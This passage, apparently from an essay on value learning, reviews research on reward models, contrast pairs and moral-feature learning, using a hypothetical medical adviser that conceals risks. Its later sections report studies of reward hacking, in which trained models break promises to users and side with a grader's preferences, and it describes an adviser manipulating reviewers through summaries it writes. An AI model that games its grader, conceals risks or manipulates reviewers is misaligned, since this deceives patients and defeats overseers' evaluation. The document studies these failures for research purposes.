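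Dancy suggested that neural networks could help explain how people classify moral situations without relying on principles. A network learns from labelled cases, so nobody has to write down a rule. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini (2010) examined this suggestion by training simple recurrent networks to classify cases of killing and letting die. These networks take in a description one piece at a time and keep a running summary of what came before.

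Guarini used the networks to question Dancy's position. Part of the argument is about analogies, which depend on degrees of similarity. We can say that Jones's case is more like Smith's than like a doctor's, and usually in what respects. Guarini suggests that moral standards are attempts to state these respects briefly and simply enough for people to take in. Dancy's particularism does not easily explain where the degrees of similarity come from.

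These small networks are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that a network's classifications may follow a rule even if the network contains no written rule. We could look for such a rule by changing one feature of a case at a time and checking whether the classification changes, as in the method of contrast pairs. Kagan's objection applies here too, since a network can easily learn that a feature matters only in combination with others.

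### Pairs that differ only in manipulation

A value learner could learn about manipulation from paired records, one in which an adviser tells a patient about a risk and one in which the adviser conceals it. Developers already use edited pairs in a similar way to train reward models, which score language models' answers. The conclusions the learner can draw depend on the other facts in the records.

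Suppose reviewers give an operation 10 if the adviser disclosed the risk and 5 if it didn't, but 10 either way if the patient had asked not to hear about risks. A learner that assumes a fixed penalty d for keeping quiet will set d to the average difference in score across the pairs of outcomes it compares. We saw earlier that the adviser discloses the risk only if d is greater than 2. If half the pairs involve patients who asked not to know, d is 2.5, and the adviser tells everyone, including them. If 70 percent of the pairs involve such patients, d is 1.5, and the adviser conceals the risk from everyone. A learner that estimates d separately for the two kinds of patient gets 0 for those who asked not to know and 5 for the rest, whatever the mixture of pairs.

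To do this, the learner has to record what patients asked for. If it doesn't, differences of 5 in some pairs and 0 in others would show that its records leave something out. But if the designers had used only patients who asked not to know, every difference would be 0, and the learner would be very confident that concealment never matters.

Cases are also poor tests when something else has gone badly wrong. If the surgeon operates on the wrong knee, reviewers may give both consultations the lowest possible score, just as greed made it hard to see the difference between killing and letting die. The most informative pairs are probably those in which the operation succeeds, the patient is satisfied and nobody discovers the concealment, because little besides the concealment could explain a lower score.

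The pairs also need to include concealment by silence. If the dishonest adviser always lies, the learner will find out that lying matters but will have no evidence about an adviser that hears a patient say "so there's no real risk" and moves on to the next question.

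## Asking people which features matter

Contrast pairs vary one feature at a time, but records of ordinary behaviour seldom do, so a learner that only watches people may never separate honesty from the signed form that goes with it. It could ask people which of the two matters, and researchers have tried several kinds of question.

### What behaviour leaves open

Someone who takes a can of anchovies off a shelf may want anchovies, or may want tuna and have picked up the wrong can. De Font-Reaulx uses this example to show that one action can fit several combinations of values and beliefs. A learner that knows the shopper hates anchovies can infer that a mistake is more likely, but some ambiguity remains however long it watches.

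Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much. They put two reward functions in the same class if both would produce exactly the same evidence, even in unlimited amounts. The learner can then find out which class contains the true reward, but not which member of the class it is. This is called partial identifiability, and its extent depends on the kind of evidence:

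| Unlimited evidence in one environment | What the learner still can't determine |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Anything about the reward that doesn't affect which actions are optimal |
| The choices of someone who errs more often when options are close in value | How an action's expected reward divides among its possible results, and any bonus for entering a state that the agent repays on leaving it |
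| Error-free comparisons of all possible stretches of behaviour | At least the scale of the rewards |
| The same comparisons, with more errors when the options are close | Only the rewards of events that can't happen |

The learner finds out more from people who make mistakes. Someone who never errs reveals only which option is better, not how much better. If errors follow the usual formula, a reviewer who picks the better option 73 percent of the time values it 1 unit more than the other, and one who picks it 95 percent of the time values it 3 units more. The learner can infer these gaps only if it knows exactly how errors depend on them, which Skalse and colleagues admit is unlikely in practice.

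Ambiguity does no harm if every reward function in the class leads to the same decision. It can do a lot of harm when the learner moves to a new environment. Suppose doctors' choices reveal that concealing a risk has an expected reward of 9.4 in a hospital where 90 percent of patients then agree to the operation. All of these rewards fit:

| Operation | Refusal | Expected reward if 90% agree | Expected reward if 50% agree |
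|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 9.4 | 7 |
| 9 | 13 | 9.4 | 11 |
| 36.75 | −236.75 | 9.4 | −100 |

In a hospital where only half the patients agree, we could get any figure. Skalse and colleagues prove this in general for rewards that depend on an action's result. If the evidence reveals only expected rewards, it doesn't limit the reward the learner may expect from an action whose results have different probabilities in the new environment. A sensible learner would prefer 10 and 4 to more extreme numbers, but only because its designers gave it that preference.

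Evidence from both hospitals would be enough to determine the values of operations and refusals, as long as those values are the same in each hospital. Only a value of 10 for operations and 4 for refusals gives 9.4 in the first hospital and 7 in the second. Combining different kinds of evidence can also help, but most of the kinds in the study leave similar questions unanswered within a single environment.

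### Reward models that pass the test and fail the task

These results assume unlimited evidence. With limited evidence, a learner may also mistake a feature that accompanies success for success itself. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) calls this reward confusion. In one of its tasks, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the agent always stops at the goal during training, still water predicts success, and the learner may conclude that people want still water. The agent can then get its reward by standing still anywhere.

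Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied the problem with simulated robots. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons, which they generated from a known correct reward, then trained robots to maximise the learned reward:

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the correct reward |
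|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In most of the feeding robot's training examples, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model should have learned to minimise the distance between spoon and mouth, but it learned to minimise the signed difference in position. Suppose the spoon is 20 cm in front of the mouth, at +20. Moving it to 0 reduces both measures. Moving it on to −20, behind the patient's head, increases the distance but lowers the signed difference further. Under the learned reward, the robot trained on it scored 277 points, while a robot that fed patients properly scored only 124.

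The problem did not show up in the accuracy figures because the test comparisons resembled the training ones. When the robots maximised the reward, they ended up in situations that neither set covered. Similarly, a medical adviser's reward model could agree with reviewers on 98 percent of ordinary consultations and still be wrong about the consultations the adviser learns to bring about.

Tien and colleagues also changed which features the reward model could observe. Removing irrelevant ones, such as joint speed, greatly improved the reaching robot. It didn't help the feeding robot, whose reward model had misused a relevant feature. Hiding the food from the feeding robot's reward model cut the robot's success from 97.3 to 4.0 percent, and it spilled the food on the way to the patient's mouth. A robot that also couldn't observe the food, but trained on the correct reward, succeeded 99 percent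 of the time. So the task was still possible, but the learner could no longer work out what it was. A learner whose records leave out disclosure likewise can't work out whether disclosure matters.

Choosing comparisons more carefully can reduce reward confusion. Chen and colleagues had their learner pick the examples that would most reduce its uncertainty about the reward, then rank each against the earlier ones. It achieved the highest average score on five of six small tasks, but there were only five runs per task, so the evidence isn't strong. The learner also picks from a fixed collection of examples. If none of them shows an agent stopping short of the goal, the learner can't distinguish still water from success, whichever comparisons it chooses.

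### Asking for the main reason

Learners can get more out of each comparison by also asking for the reason behind it. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two ways for a car to drive and asked which they preferred. They then asked which feature was most responsible for the preference. If all the weights are positive, their model gives the probability that someone names feature i as

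P(i) ∝ exp(β wᵢ |Δᵢ|)

Here wᵢ is the weight the person puts on the feature, Δᵢ is how much the two options differ in it, and β is higher for people who answer more reliably. After each answer, the learner raises the probability of the weights that made the answer likely.

Suppose a reviewer prefers a consultation with disclosure and a signed form to one with neither. On one hypothesis, disclosure has a weight of 3 and the form a weight of 1. On the other, the weights are reversed. Both hypotheses predict the preference equally well, so the comparison can't separate them. Now suppose the reviewer is asked which feature matters more and names disclosure. If β is 1, that answer has a probability of 0.88 under the first hypothesis and 0.12 under the second. It shifts the odds toward the first hypothesis by a factor of about 7, and nobody has to find a consultation with disclosure and no form.

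Ten people took part in the main experiment. Each answered 20 questions that asked only for a preference and 20 that also asked for the main feature behind it. They then compared the driving styles the system had learned from each set of answers, and chose the one based on the questions about features 74 percent of the time. In a pilot study, people also seemed to compare the options more accurately when they had to give a reason. This may be because the system chose pairs that differed in only a few features.

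The study is small and very old for machine learning research, but its main limitation remains. Someone has to list the features before the learner can ask about them. Basu and colleagues gave the system seven that people could understand, such as speed and distance from other cars.

A learner also shouldn't assume that a feature is unimportant because nobody names it. Suppose a surgeon in one of two consultations operated on the wrong knee, and that matters four times as much as the concealment. Reviewers will name the knee. Under the formula, this isn't evidence that concealment is unimportant, because they would name the knee whether concealment mattered a quarter as much or not at all. A learner that only counted mentions of each feature would conclude that concealment hardly matters.

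### Asking which cases are alike

People can't always list the features they care about, but they may still be able to recognise similar cases. In *SIRL* (2023), Bobu, Liu and colleagues showed people three robot movements at a time and asked which two were most alike. A neural network turned each movement into a list of numbers, and the answers trained the network to put similar movements close together. If a person pairs a with b and leaves out c, the network's error is

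max(D(a, b) − D(a, c) + m, 0)

where D is the squared distance between two movements' numbers and m is a margin. If D(a, b) is 4, D(a, c) is 1 and m is 1, the error is 4. It falls to zero once a is closer to b than to c by at least the margin. The training adds the same error measured from b. The learner can then use the trained network to learn different people's preferences, which may put different weights on the same features.

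In simulations with up to 1,000 answers, training the network on similarity questions worked better than training it to reconstruct movements or to predict preferences. Networks trained on preferences often did worse than networks with random weights, probably because they had learned features that only happened to accompany what people preferred. But similarity questions still needed many answers. In the more complex of two simulated environments, the method did no better than chance after 100 answers.

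Bobu and colleagues then collected 100 similarity answers from each of ten people. The resulting network was about twice as good as a random one at predicting the two relevant features, the robot's distance from a table and from a laptop. It also helped the learner predict the preferences of people whose similarity answers it hadn't used. But the experimenters had told all the participants about the two features beforehand, and concede that they "almost 'engineered'" how participants thought about the task. Some participants still struggled when two movements matched on one feature and differed on the other.

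This difficulty is part of the question itself. Consider three consultations:

- a heart operation after the adviser disclosed the risk
- a heart operation after the adviser concealed it
- an eye operation after the adviser disclosed the risk

A surgeon might pair the two heart operations, and a member of an ethics committee might pair the two honest consultations. Neither is mistaken, because "alike" is unclear until we say in what respect. The surgeon's answers would train the learner to put honest and dishonest heart operations close together. We could ask which two are most alike morally, but then the learner would depend on people who have already decided which features are moral ones.

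### Turning instructions into masks

An instruction can also tell a learner what to ignore. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, use a language model to turn a description of a task into a mask, which hides the parts of a scene that don't matter. The method has three steps:

1. List the objects in the scene and their properties in words.
2. Have the language model decide which items on the list matter for the task.
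3. Hide everything else, and train the robot on what remains.

The mask for "something that can hold water" should keep pans, bowls and other containers of any colour. Peng and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world with 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures. The masks resembled hand-designed ones but took a fraction of the time to make. They also helped robots cope with misleading correlations in their training data. The language model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so current models would probably do better.

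A mask of this kind fixes the outcome partition in advance, so later evidence can't correct a mistake in it. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, therefore tried a softer version. Their learner can still observe the masked features, but it pays a penalty whenever changing one of them would change the reward:

total error = error in explaining the demonstrations + λ × sensitivity to masked features

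A simplified calculation shows how this could protect the medical adviser from a bad mask. Suppose reviewers' verdicts imply that concealment makes an operation worse by 5, but the mask wrongly lists disclosure as irrelevant. The learner chooses its estimate of the difference, d, to minimize the error (5 − d)² + λd, which gives d = 5 − λ/2. When λ is 4, d is 3, which is more than the 2 needed for the adviser to disclose the risk. When λ is 8, d is 1, so the adviser conceals it. A hard mask would set d to 0 from the start.

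In the experiments, a robot arm handed over a mug near a table, a laptop and a person. Learners without masks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations, on average, to match learners with soft masks. Hard masks worked well when they were correct. When a language model produced them, they performed poorly, especially with more demonstrations, probably because they hid features the learner needed.

People's instructions are often vague. Someone who tells the robot to "stay away" might mean the laptop, the table or the person. The system gave a second language model the demonstration along with the shortest path between the same two points, and had it work out what the person was avoiding. The resulting instructions included the right one 76.4 percent of the time. Hwang and colleagues then checked the masks:

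| Instruction | Features kept that were relevant | Relevant features kept |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Clarified by the language model | 70.5% | 88.2% |
| Clear from the start | 78.9% | 100% |

Clarifying an instruction removed many irrelevant features. It may also have removed a few relevant ones, though that difference is small enough to be due to chance. Keeping an irrelevant feature only slows a learner down, so the loss of relevant features, shown in the last column, matters more for a value learner.

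The perfect score in that column is less reassuring than it looks because the clear instructions described what the simulated person cared about, and real instructions seldom do. If a hospital told its adviser to "help patients recover quickly", the instruction would be clear, but a language model that followed it literally would mask disclosure even if the hospital also cared about it.

### Whether human-like similarity helps with moral judgements

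The experiments described so far have been about cars, cups and spoons. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested a related idea on moral judgements. If somebody tells an agent off for taking sweets, the agent should avoid other kinds of theft without having to try each one. To do that, it has to treat actions as similar when people do.

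They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, adapted from a collection of moral scenarios called ETHICS. The list includes "Steal a quarter from the store keeper", "Refuse to pay a taxi after it gives you a ride to work" and "Wear a scary costume to the costume party". They recruited 200 people to rate how similar the actions were, covering all 1,225 pairs. Another 200 rated the actions on ten scales, including morality, honesty and fairness.

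Wynn and colleagues then took similarity ratings for the same pairs from 20 language models. They gave each model's ratings to a simple learning agent, which used them to guess an action's score from the scores of similar actions. The agent made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions and learned from people's ratings of the actions it chose. It then had to choose among the other 25 without feedback.

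On the new actions, agents generally did better if their similarity ratings were closer to people's. The correlation between human-likeness and the average score was 0.63 for morality and 0.41 for honesty. Human-likeness didn't help agents predict how difficult an action was, perhaps because difficulty varies so much from person to person. The benefits were weaker while the agents were still learning. During that period, the correlation for honesty was only 0.08, and on the morality scale the more human-like agents took slightly more bad actions, though fewer very bad ones.

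A control experiment measured similarity by comparing the lengths of the descriptions. Agents using this measure made 438 bad choices out of 1,000 among new actions on the morality scale, compared with 18 for agents using people's own ratings. Description length is a very weak alternative, but the result confirms that the choice of similarity measure matters.

Nobody told the people in this study in what respect to compare the actions, but their similarity ratings still helped with nearly all the scales. This is some evidence against my worry about similarity questions, because people who compare theft with fare-dodging seem to consider moral features without a prompt. But few pairs of the 50 actions differ in only one morally relevant way, as honest and dishonest consultations do. If the learner's similarity rating for two such consultations is 0.9, and people score the dishonest one 5 points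 below average, this kind of agent would predict, with no other evidence, that the honest one is 4.5 points below average.

This is more likely with some of the language models, because their prompt was about how "related" two actions were, and telling the truth is closely related to lying. An agent could still learn the difference from scores for both consultations, but it would start with the wrong expectation.

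The experiment is also too easy for current systems. When Wynn and colleagues let chatbots choose actions directly, most averaged less than one bad choice per run. The ratings are averages over English-speaking internet users in the United States, so an agent that matched them perfectly would learn only what that group thinks on average.

### Starting from a list of named values

More recent work separates what each value means from how much a person cares about it. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues start with a list of named values for a particular setting. The learner then has to infer a reward for each value and the weights that each person gives them:

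R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …

For the medical adviser, R₁ might measure how much a consultation promotes health and R₂ how honest it is. Two patients could agree about which consultations are honest but disagree about how much honesty matters. Dietrich and List similarly separate relevant properties from how they are weighed, but here the learner can also work out from examples what a word like "honesty" refers to.

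Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tried their method on two simulated problems. In one, about firefighters, the meanings of the values were especially hard to learn. In the other, travellers chose routes through a road network based on Shanghai's, and correlations between the values made the weights hard to learn. The signed form raised the same problem. If recorded consultations that score higher for health always score higher for honesty by the same amount, weights of 0.9 for health and 0.1 for honesty fit people's choices as well as 0.1 for health and 0.9 for honesty. But a consultation that scores 10 for health and 0 for honesty is worth 9 with the first pair of weights and 1 with the second.

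Naming values at least makes it possible to ask about them one at a time. A reviewer who has only seen honest doctors can still say which of two invented consultations would be more honest. But the learner depends on someone having put honesty on the list, and the method leaves that to an earlier step, such as interviews with the people affected.

### Features that nobody mentions

People are likely to leave out whatever they take for granted. Patients who have always had honest doctors will talk about waiting times and pain relief, because those vary in their experience. A question with a fixed list of answers makes the omission harder to notice. If disclosure isn't on the list, a reviewer who objects to concealment has to choose another feature or answer "I don't know". In Basu and colleagues' model, "I don't know" is a sign that the listed features contribute about equally, so the learner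 would miss the objection. A separate "something else" option would be an easy fix, and the learner could then ask what the reviewer had in mind.

It is harder to protect the answers from the learner itself. Bobu and colleagues influenced their participants just by explaining the task, even though they were trying not to. An adviser that gains from approval has a reason to influence its reviewers on purpose. If it writes the summaries they read, it can leave out whether it mentioned the risk, and the reviewers will sincerely report that the honest and dishonest consultations are exactly alike.

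## Which differences language models and their reward models respond to

Reviewers can't read every response a language model produces, so they compare a sample. Developers use their judgments to train a reward model, a second network that scores new responses in the reviewers' place. If developers then use those scores to train a model that gives medical advice, it will learn to respond to whatever differences change the scores.

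Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, describe a common way to train a reward model. The network takes a prompt x and a response y and produces a number r(x, y). Training assumes that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

and adjusts the network to make the reviewers' actual choices as probable as possible.

The reward model has to learn from the comparisons which features of a response matter and how much, because nobody specifies them. If a warning about a risk never changes the score, the model in effect treats responses with and without the warning as equivalent. It may also distinguish responses by a feature that few reviewers would call important, as it does if bullet points raise the score. In the notation used earlier, r corresponds to U(h) = u(f(h)), but we can't identify f and u separately in the network.

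A reward model can respond only to differences in the text it receives. Suppose two advisers both write "I know of no serious risks", and one of them does know of a serious risk. Their responses are identical, so they get the same score, however good the reward model is.

### Same content, different wording

Wu and colleagues tested whether reward models respond to differences that shouldn't count. They started from RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs in which one response is better than the other. They then edited the pairs in 28 ways that should leave the better response better, and checked how often ten leading reward models still gave it the higher score. These are some of the results for one of the ten, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B:

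| Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Put quotation marks around everything | 91% | 92% |
| Add typing errors | 91% | 87% |
| Add filler such as "and true is true" five times | 92% | 85% |
| Paraphrase | 91% | 75% |
| Swap the answer formats in maths problems | 95% | 73% |
| Replace letters with look-alikes from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
| Label each line of the better program "bad" and of the worse one "good" | 93% | 22% |
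| Paste each program after the end of the other, where it never runs | 93% | 15% |

Guessing would give 50 percent, so after the last two edits this model preferred the worse program most of the time. Adding filler, the edit that comes closest to changing only the length, lowered most models' accuracy by 0 to 7 points but raised one model's by 13. The classifier that did best before the edits no longer did best after 18 of the 28.

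The maths result is the clearest case of a reward model relying on the wrong feature. In RewardBench, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, and the incorrect one always puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats doesn't change the mathematics, so some of the original 95 percent probably came from recognising the box. The look-alike letters are weaker evidence because, although a person can't see the difference, the network receives different characters and may fail to recognise the words.

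Wu and colleagues also tried a repair. They trained a reward model on scored responses and added a penalty for scoring a response y differently from its paraphrase y′:

error = (r(x, y) − score)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

With α set to 10, the edits lowered accuracy on ordinary conversations by 7.9 points instead of 15.3. Although the training used only paraphrases, it also made the model more robust to very different edits. But accuracy on the unedited conversations fell from 93.6 to 90.5 percent, and the repaired model did slightly worse than the standard one on safety questions, even when they were edited.

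The repair depends on the paraphrases meaning the same as the originals. A language model wrote them, and Wu and colleagues checked only a few by hand. Suppose a response warns that one patient in fifty loses some sight, and the paraphrase says that complications are uncommon. If reviewers scored the original 10, the reward model can reduce its error to zero by scoring both versions 10. It would then have learned to score a vague warning as highly as a clear one.

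### Teaching with edited pairs

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, try to teach a reward model both what to respond to and what to ignore. Their method, Crome, starts from about 60,000 existing comparisons and works as follows:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, looks at a question and two answers and names five qualities that a good answer to that question should have.
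2. For each quality, it rewrites the rejected answer to improve that quality alone, and rewrites the preferred answer to make that quality alone worse. In each new pair, the label favours the version with more of the quality.
3. The method attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
4. A filter keeps the new pairs that a standard reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.
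5. The final reward model trains on the original comparisons and the new pairs together.

The ties deal with a problem that the rewriting creates. If the language model makes an answer more complete, it usually makes it longer too, so the reward model might learn to reward length. But if the question is about baking bread, a short answer about global warming and a long one are equally useless. For each tie, training adds the error

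−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^−Δ). The error is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are 2 apart. The reward model therefore learns that length earns nothing unless the answer is relevant.

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with a standard reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also mixes in answers to other questions. All three started from the same language model, Gemma-2-9B:

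| Method | New pairs like the training data | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

Judged by the first column, Crome would have seemed to make no improvement. Similarly, the reward models for Tien and colleagues' robots did well on familiar comparisons and failed elsewhere.

Crome's benefit was smaller when Srivastava and colleagues used reward models to select answers to harmful requests. When the reward model picked the best of 32 candidate answers, the requests succeeded 42.1 percent of the time with the standard reward model and 39.4 percent with Crome. With two candidates, the figures were 32.8 and 32.2 percent. Harmful requests succeeded more often with more candidates under both models, presumably because there were more chances to find an answer that the reward model overrated.

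### Who chooses the qualities

In Crome, a language model chooses the qualities, makes the edits and checks them. In Srivastava and colleagues' worked example, someone asks for a table showing two causes of global warming, and Gemini lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness, in that order of importance. Elsewhere, the paper gives formatting as one of its main examples of a feature that reward models should ignore. Both classifications may be right, because this person asked for a table. If they are, no fixed list can separate the relevant features from the rest, and the language model has to judge each question separately.

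Gemini's notes on conciseness are more worrying for the medical adviser because they list "Omission of essential details or context" among the things that make an answer more concise. A rewrite that followed this literally could delete the warning about a risk, and the label would then train the reward model to prefer the version without it. The check on the edits is supposed to catch such side effects, and in the worked example it did reject the conciseness rewrite. But it could miss a deleted warning if the language model doing the checking doesn't recognize that the warning matters.

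If honesty isn't among the five qualities, the reward model can still learn about it from the original comparisons, but no edited pairs isolate it. The ties don't teach the model about honesty either. If the question is about bread, the method would label an honest and a dishonest answer about an operation as equal, because both are equally irrelevant.

Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised version of the method, the error grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features, so a learner could cope with a huge number of them. But the proof assumes that the true reward depends only on the qualities that the edits vary, and that changing those qualities doesn't change the irrelevant features. The first assumption means that somebody has already found the relevant qualities. The second conflicts with the paper's observation that edits to a relevant quality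 can change irrelevant features too.

Crome's accuracy depends somewhat on the choice of language model. On reWordBench, it was 72.7 percent with Gemini and 67.9 percent when Srivastava and colleagues used Gemma-3-27B instead, which still beat the other two methods. Crome therefore moves part of the problem of working out which differences matter from the reward model to the language model, whose mistakes enter the training data labeled as correct.

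### Blue hair and thin children

Language models can usually discuss honesty or harm at length when a question mentions them, but choosing qualities for a reward model requires noticing what matters without a hint. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discerning What Matters* that most tests of moral reasoning remove this difficulty. The test's writer has already separated the relevant facts from the irrelevant ones. A typical story leaves out details such as the weather and the furniture, uses words such as "steal" or "lie", and ends by asking which of two things to do.

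Two experiments used 12 stories each. The first took them from published research, and the second used new ones, with loaded language removed and irrelevant details added. In one of the new stories, a man has to decide whether to switch off his grandmother's life support at her request. It is a cold day, the walls are white, and his grandmother has blue hair. In another, a volunteer for a cat rescue visits a cluttered home to see whether it is suitable for a cat, and meets three thin children in threadbare clothes. His boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw. A reader who thinks only about the cat will miss the possibility that the children need help.

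Six language models and a group of ordinary people each listed up to five morally relevant features of a story and divided 100 points of importance among them. They then gave reasons, recommended an action and said what else they would want to know. About 590 raters per experiment compared the responses two at a time. On picking out the relevant features, the results imply that raters would choose a model's response over a person's this often:

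| Model | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

On the published stories, no model did significantly worse than people at any of the five tasks. On the new stories, three models did worse at finding the relevant features, and two of those also did worse at weighing them, but none did significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. This suggests that the models' main weakness was noticing what mattered, which Crome relies on a language model to do.

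The differences are modest, although Kilov and colleagues call the result a striking reversal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did worst, would still win about four comparisons in ten. The human responses were also better than average, because the experimenters collected several for each story and kept the best, while they used each model's first response.

The irrelevant details may also not have caused the drop. The second experiment used different stories, which could not have been in the models' training data, and most of its raters lived in Britain rather than North America. A proper contrast pair would present the same story with and without the blue hair. In addition, the raters decided what counted as relevant, and they saw no clear difference between professional philosophers and everyone else. Philosophers may be no better at this, or the raters may be unable to tell when they are.

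Much stronger models have since replaced all six, so these percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The experiment's design is still useful for testing any model that will choose qualities for a reward model. For example, developers could put "the adviser did not mention the risk" among notes about parking and ward temperature, and see whether the model lists it.

### When the answer is usually "no"

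A model can also find the relevant features but still judge differently depending on the form of the question. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with people on realistic dilemmas. Its first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. According to the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, the models were GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The experimenters asked the models both to give advice and to answer as if they were participants.

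In dilemmas between self-interest and the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. In moral dilemmas, they showed a stronger omission bias, meaning they were more inclined than people to favour doing nothing over acting. A second study with 490 people found the same bias. Cheung and colleagues report that every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", a bias people didn't have, so rephrasing a question could reverse the advice even though the physical action stayed the same. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, this happened across different models, prompting methods and types of dilemma.

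A hospital that used such a model to review consultations could get opposite verdicts on the same record by wording the question differently. The answer "no" to "Should the adviser have mentioned the risk?" would mean that the omission was acceptable, but "no" to "Was the adviser right to leave out the risk?" would mean that it was wrong. A learner trained on these verdicts might infer that a difference in wording is a real difference between outcomes, as it might with Tversky and Kahneman's "200 will be saved" and "400 will die".

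Wording each question both ways, so that "no" means doing nothing in one version and acting in the other, separates omission bias from a preference for answering "no". Suppose an impartial judge would favour inaction in half of a set of dilemmas. A model favours it 80 percent of the time when "no" means doing nothing and 60 percent when "no" means acting. Averaging the two cancels the effect of the wording and gives 70 percent, so the omission bias is 20 points. The preference for "no" moves the result by 10 points in either direction. *OMIT the Action* (2026) addresses the problem of measuring omission bias independently of framing.

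The omission bias is probably the more serious of the two for the medical adviser, because the adviser conceals risks by saying nothing. A reviewer that is lenient about omissions would approve many of the adviser's worst consultations, and changing the wording would not reveal the pattern.

### Siding with the grader

A model may pass all these tests for the wrong reasons. Haas and colleagues, whose work is discussed in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), distinguish moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them for appropriate reasons). A model might imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

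One inappropriate reason for giving an answer would be that the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs, such as a reward model or a set of software tests, will score it highly. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that pursues high scores behaves exactly like one that pursues the developers' aims. Similarly, we can't tell whether taste or colour matters to Schwarz's coffee drinker until somebody swaps the cups.

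Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of a model, each on its own set of thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other set, these preferences are swapped. They then gave both copies the same task. They used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognise a test.

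Both sets of documents have to describe the grader's preferences as conflicting with another party's. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preferences, and models inferred that the other parties shared them. A change in behaviour could then mean that the model was trying to please its users rather than the grader. To check the improved method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

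They applied it to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed at improving capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has promised its supervisor to be honest but can complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. It broke the promise this often:

| Stage of training | If it believes the grader rewards completing the task | If it believes the grader rewards honesty |
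|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later model was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, and much less honest when it believed that honesty would not be rewarded. If the developers had tested it only with a grader that rewarded honesty, they would have seen an improvement.

The same tendency appeared with features that have no moral importance, such as whether a program uses single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, models from later stages of training increasingly sided with the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership. The results changed much less during training when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and leadership, so the models were not just becoming more responsive to whatever they read.

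The promise test compared only two stages, and the strength of the wider trend varied between evaluations. Both sets of documents also had the side effect of making the earlier model break fewer promises, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The later model stayed close to its original rate of breaking promises when the documents described a grader that rewards completing the task, as we would expect if it already believed this.

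Some of the models' reasoning is consistent with this. In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, a user asks for an odd number, but a block of data shows that the grader rewards even ones. The model decides to satisfy the grader instead of the user. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

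An adviser trained in this way might treat two histories as the same outcome whenever the grader would score them equally. It would then treat telling a patient about a risk and concealing it undetectably as equivalent, even if it could explain why honesty matters. Training a model on users' approval can even teach it to manipulate those users. Adding more consultations to the training data wouldn't correct the adviser as long as it could predict the grader's verdicts on them, because it would give the same answers as an honest adviser and get full marks.

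## Comparing a manipulated history with an unmanipulated one

A learner may learn from reviewers that concealment matters and still not know how much worse it makes a patient's history. To find out, it has to compare the manipulated history with an unmanipulated counterpart. Some of the medical adviser's patients have two possible counterparts, and the two comparisons lead to opposite conclusions.

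### Two counterparts for one patient

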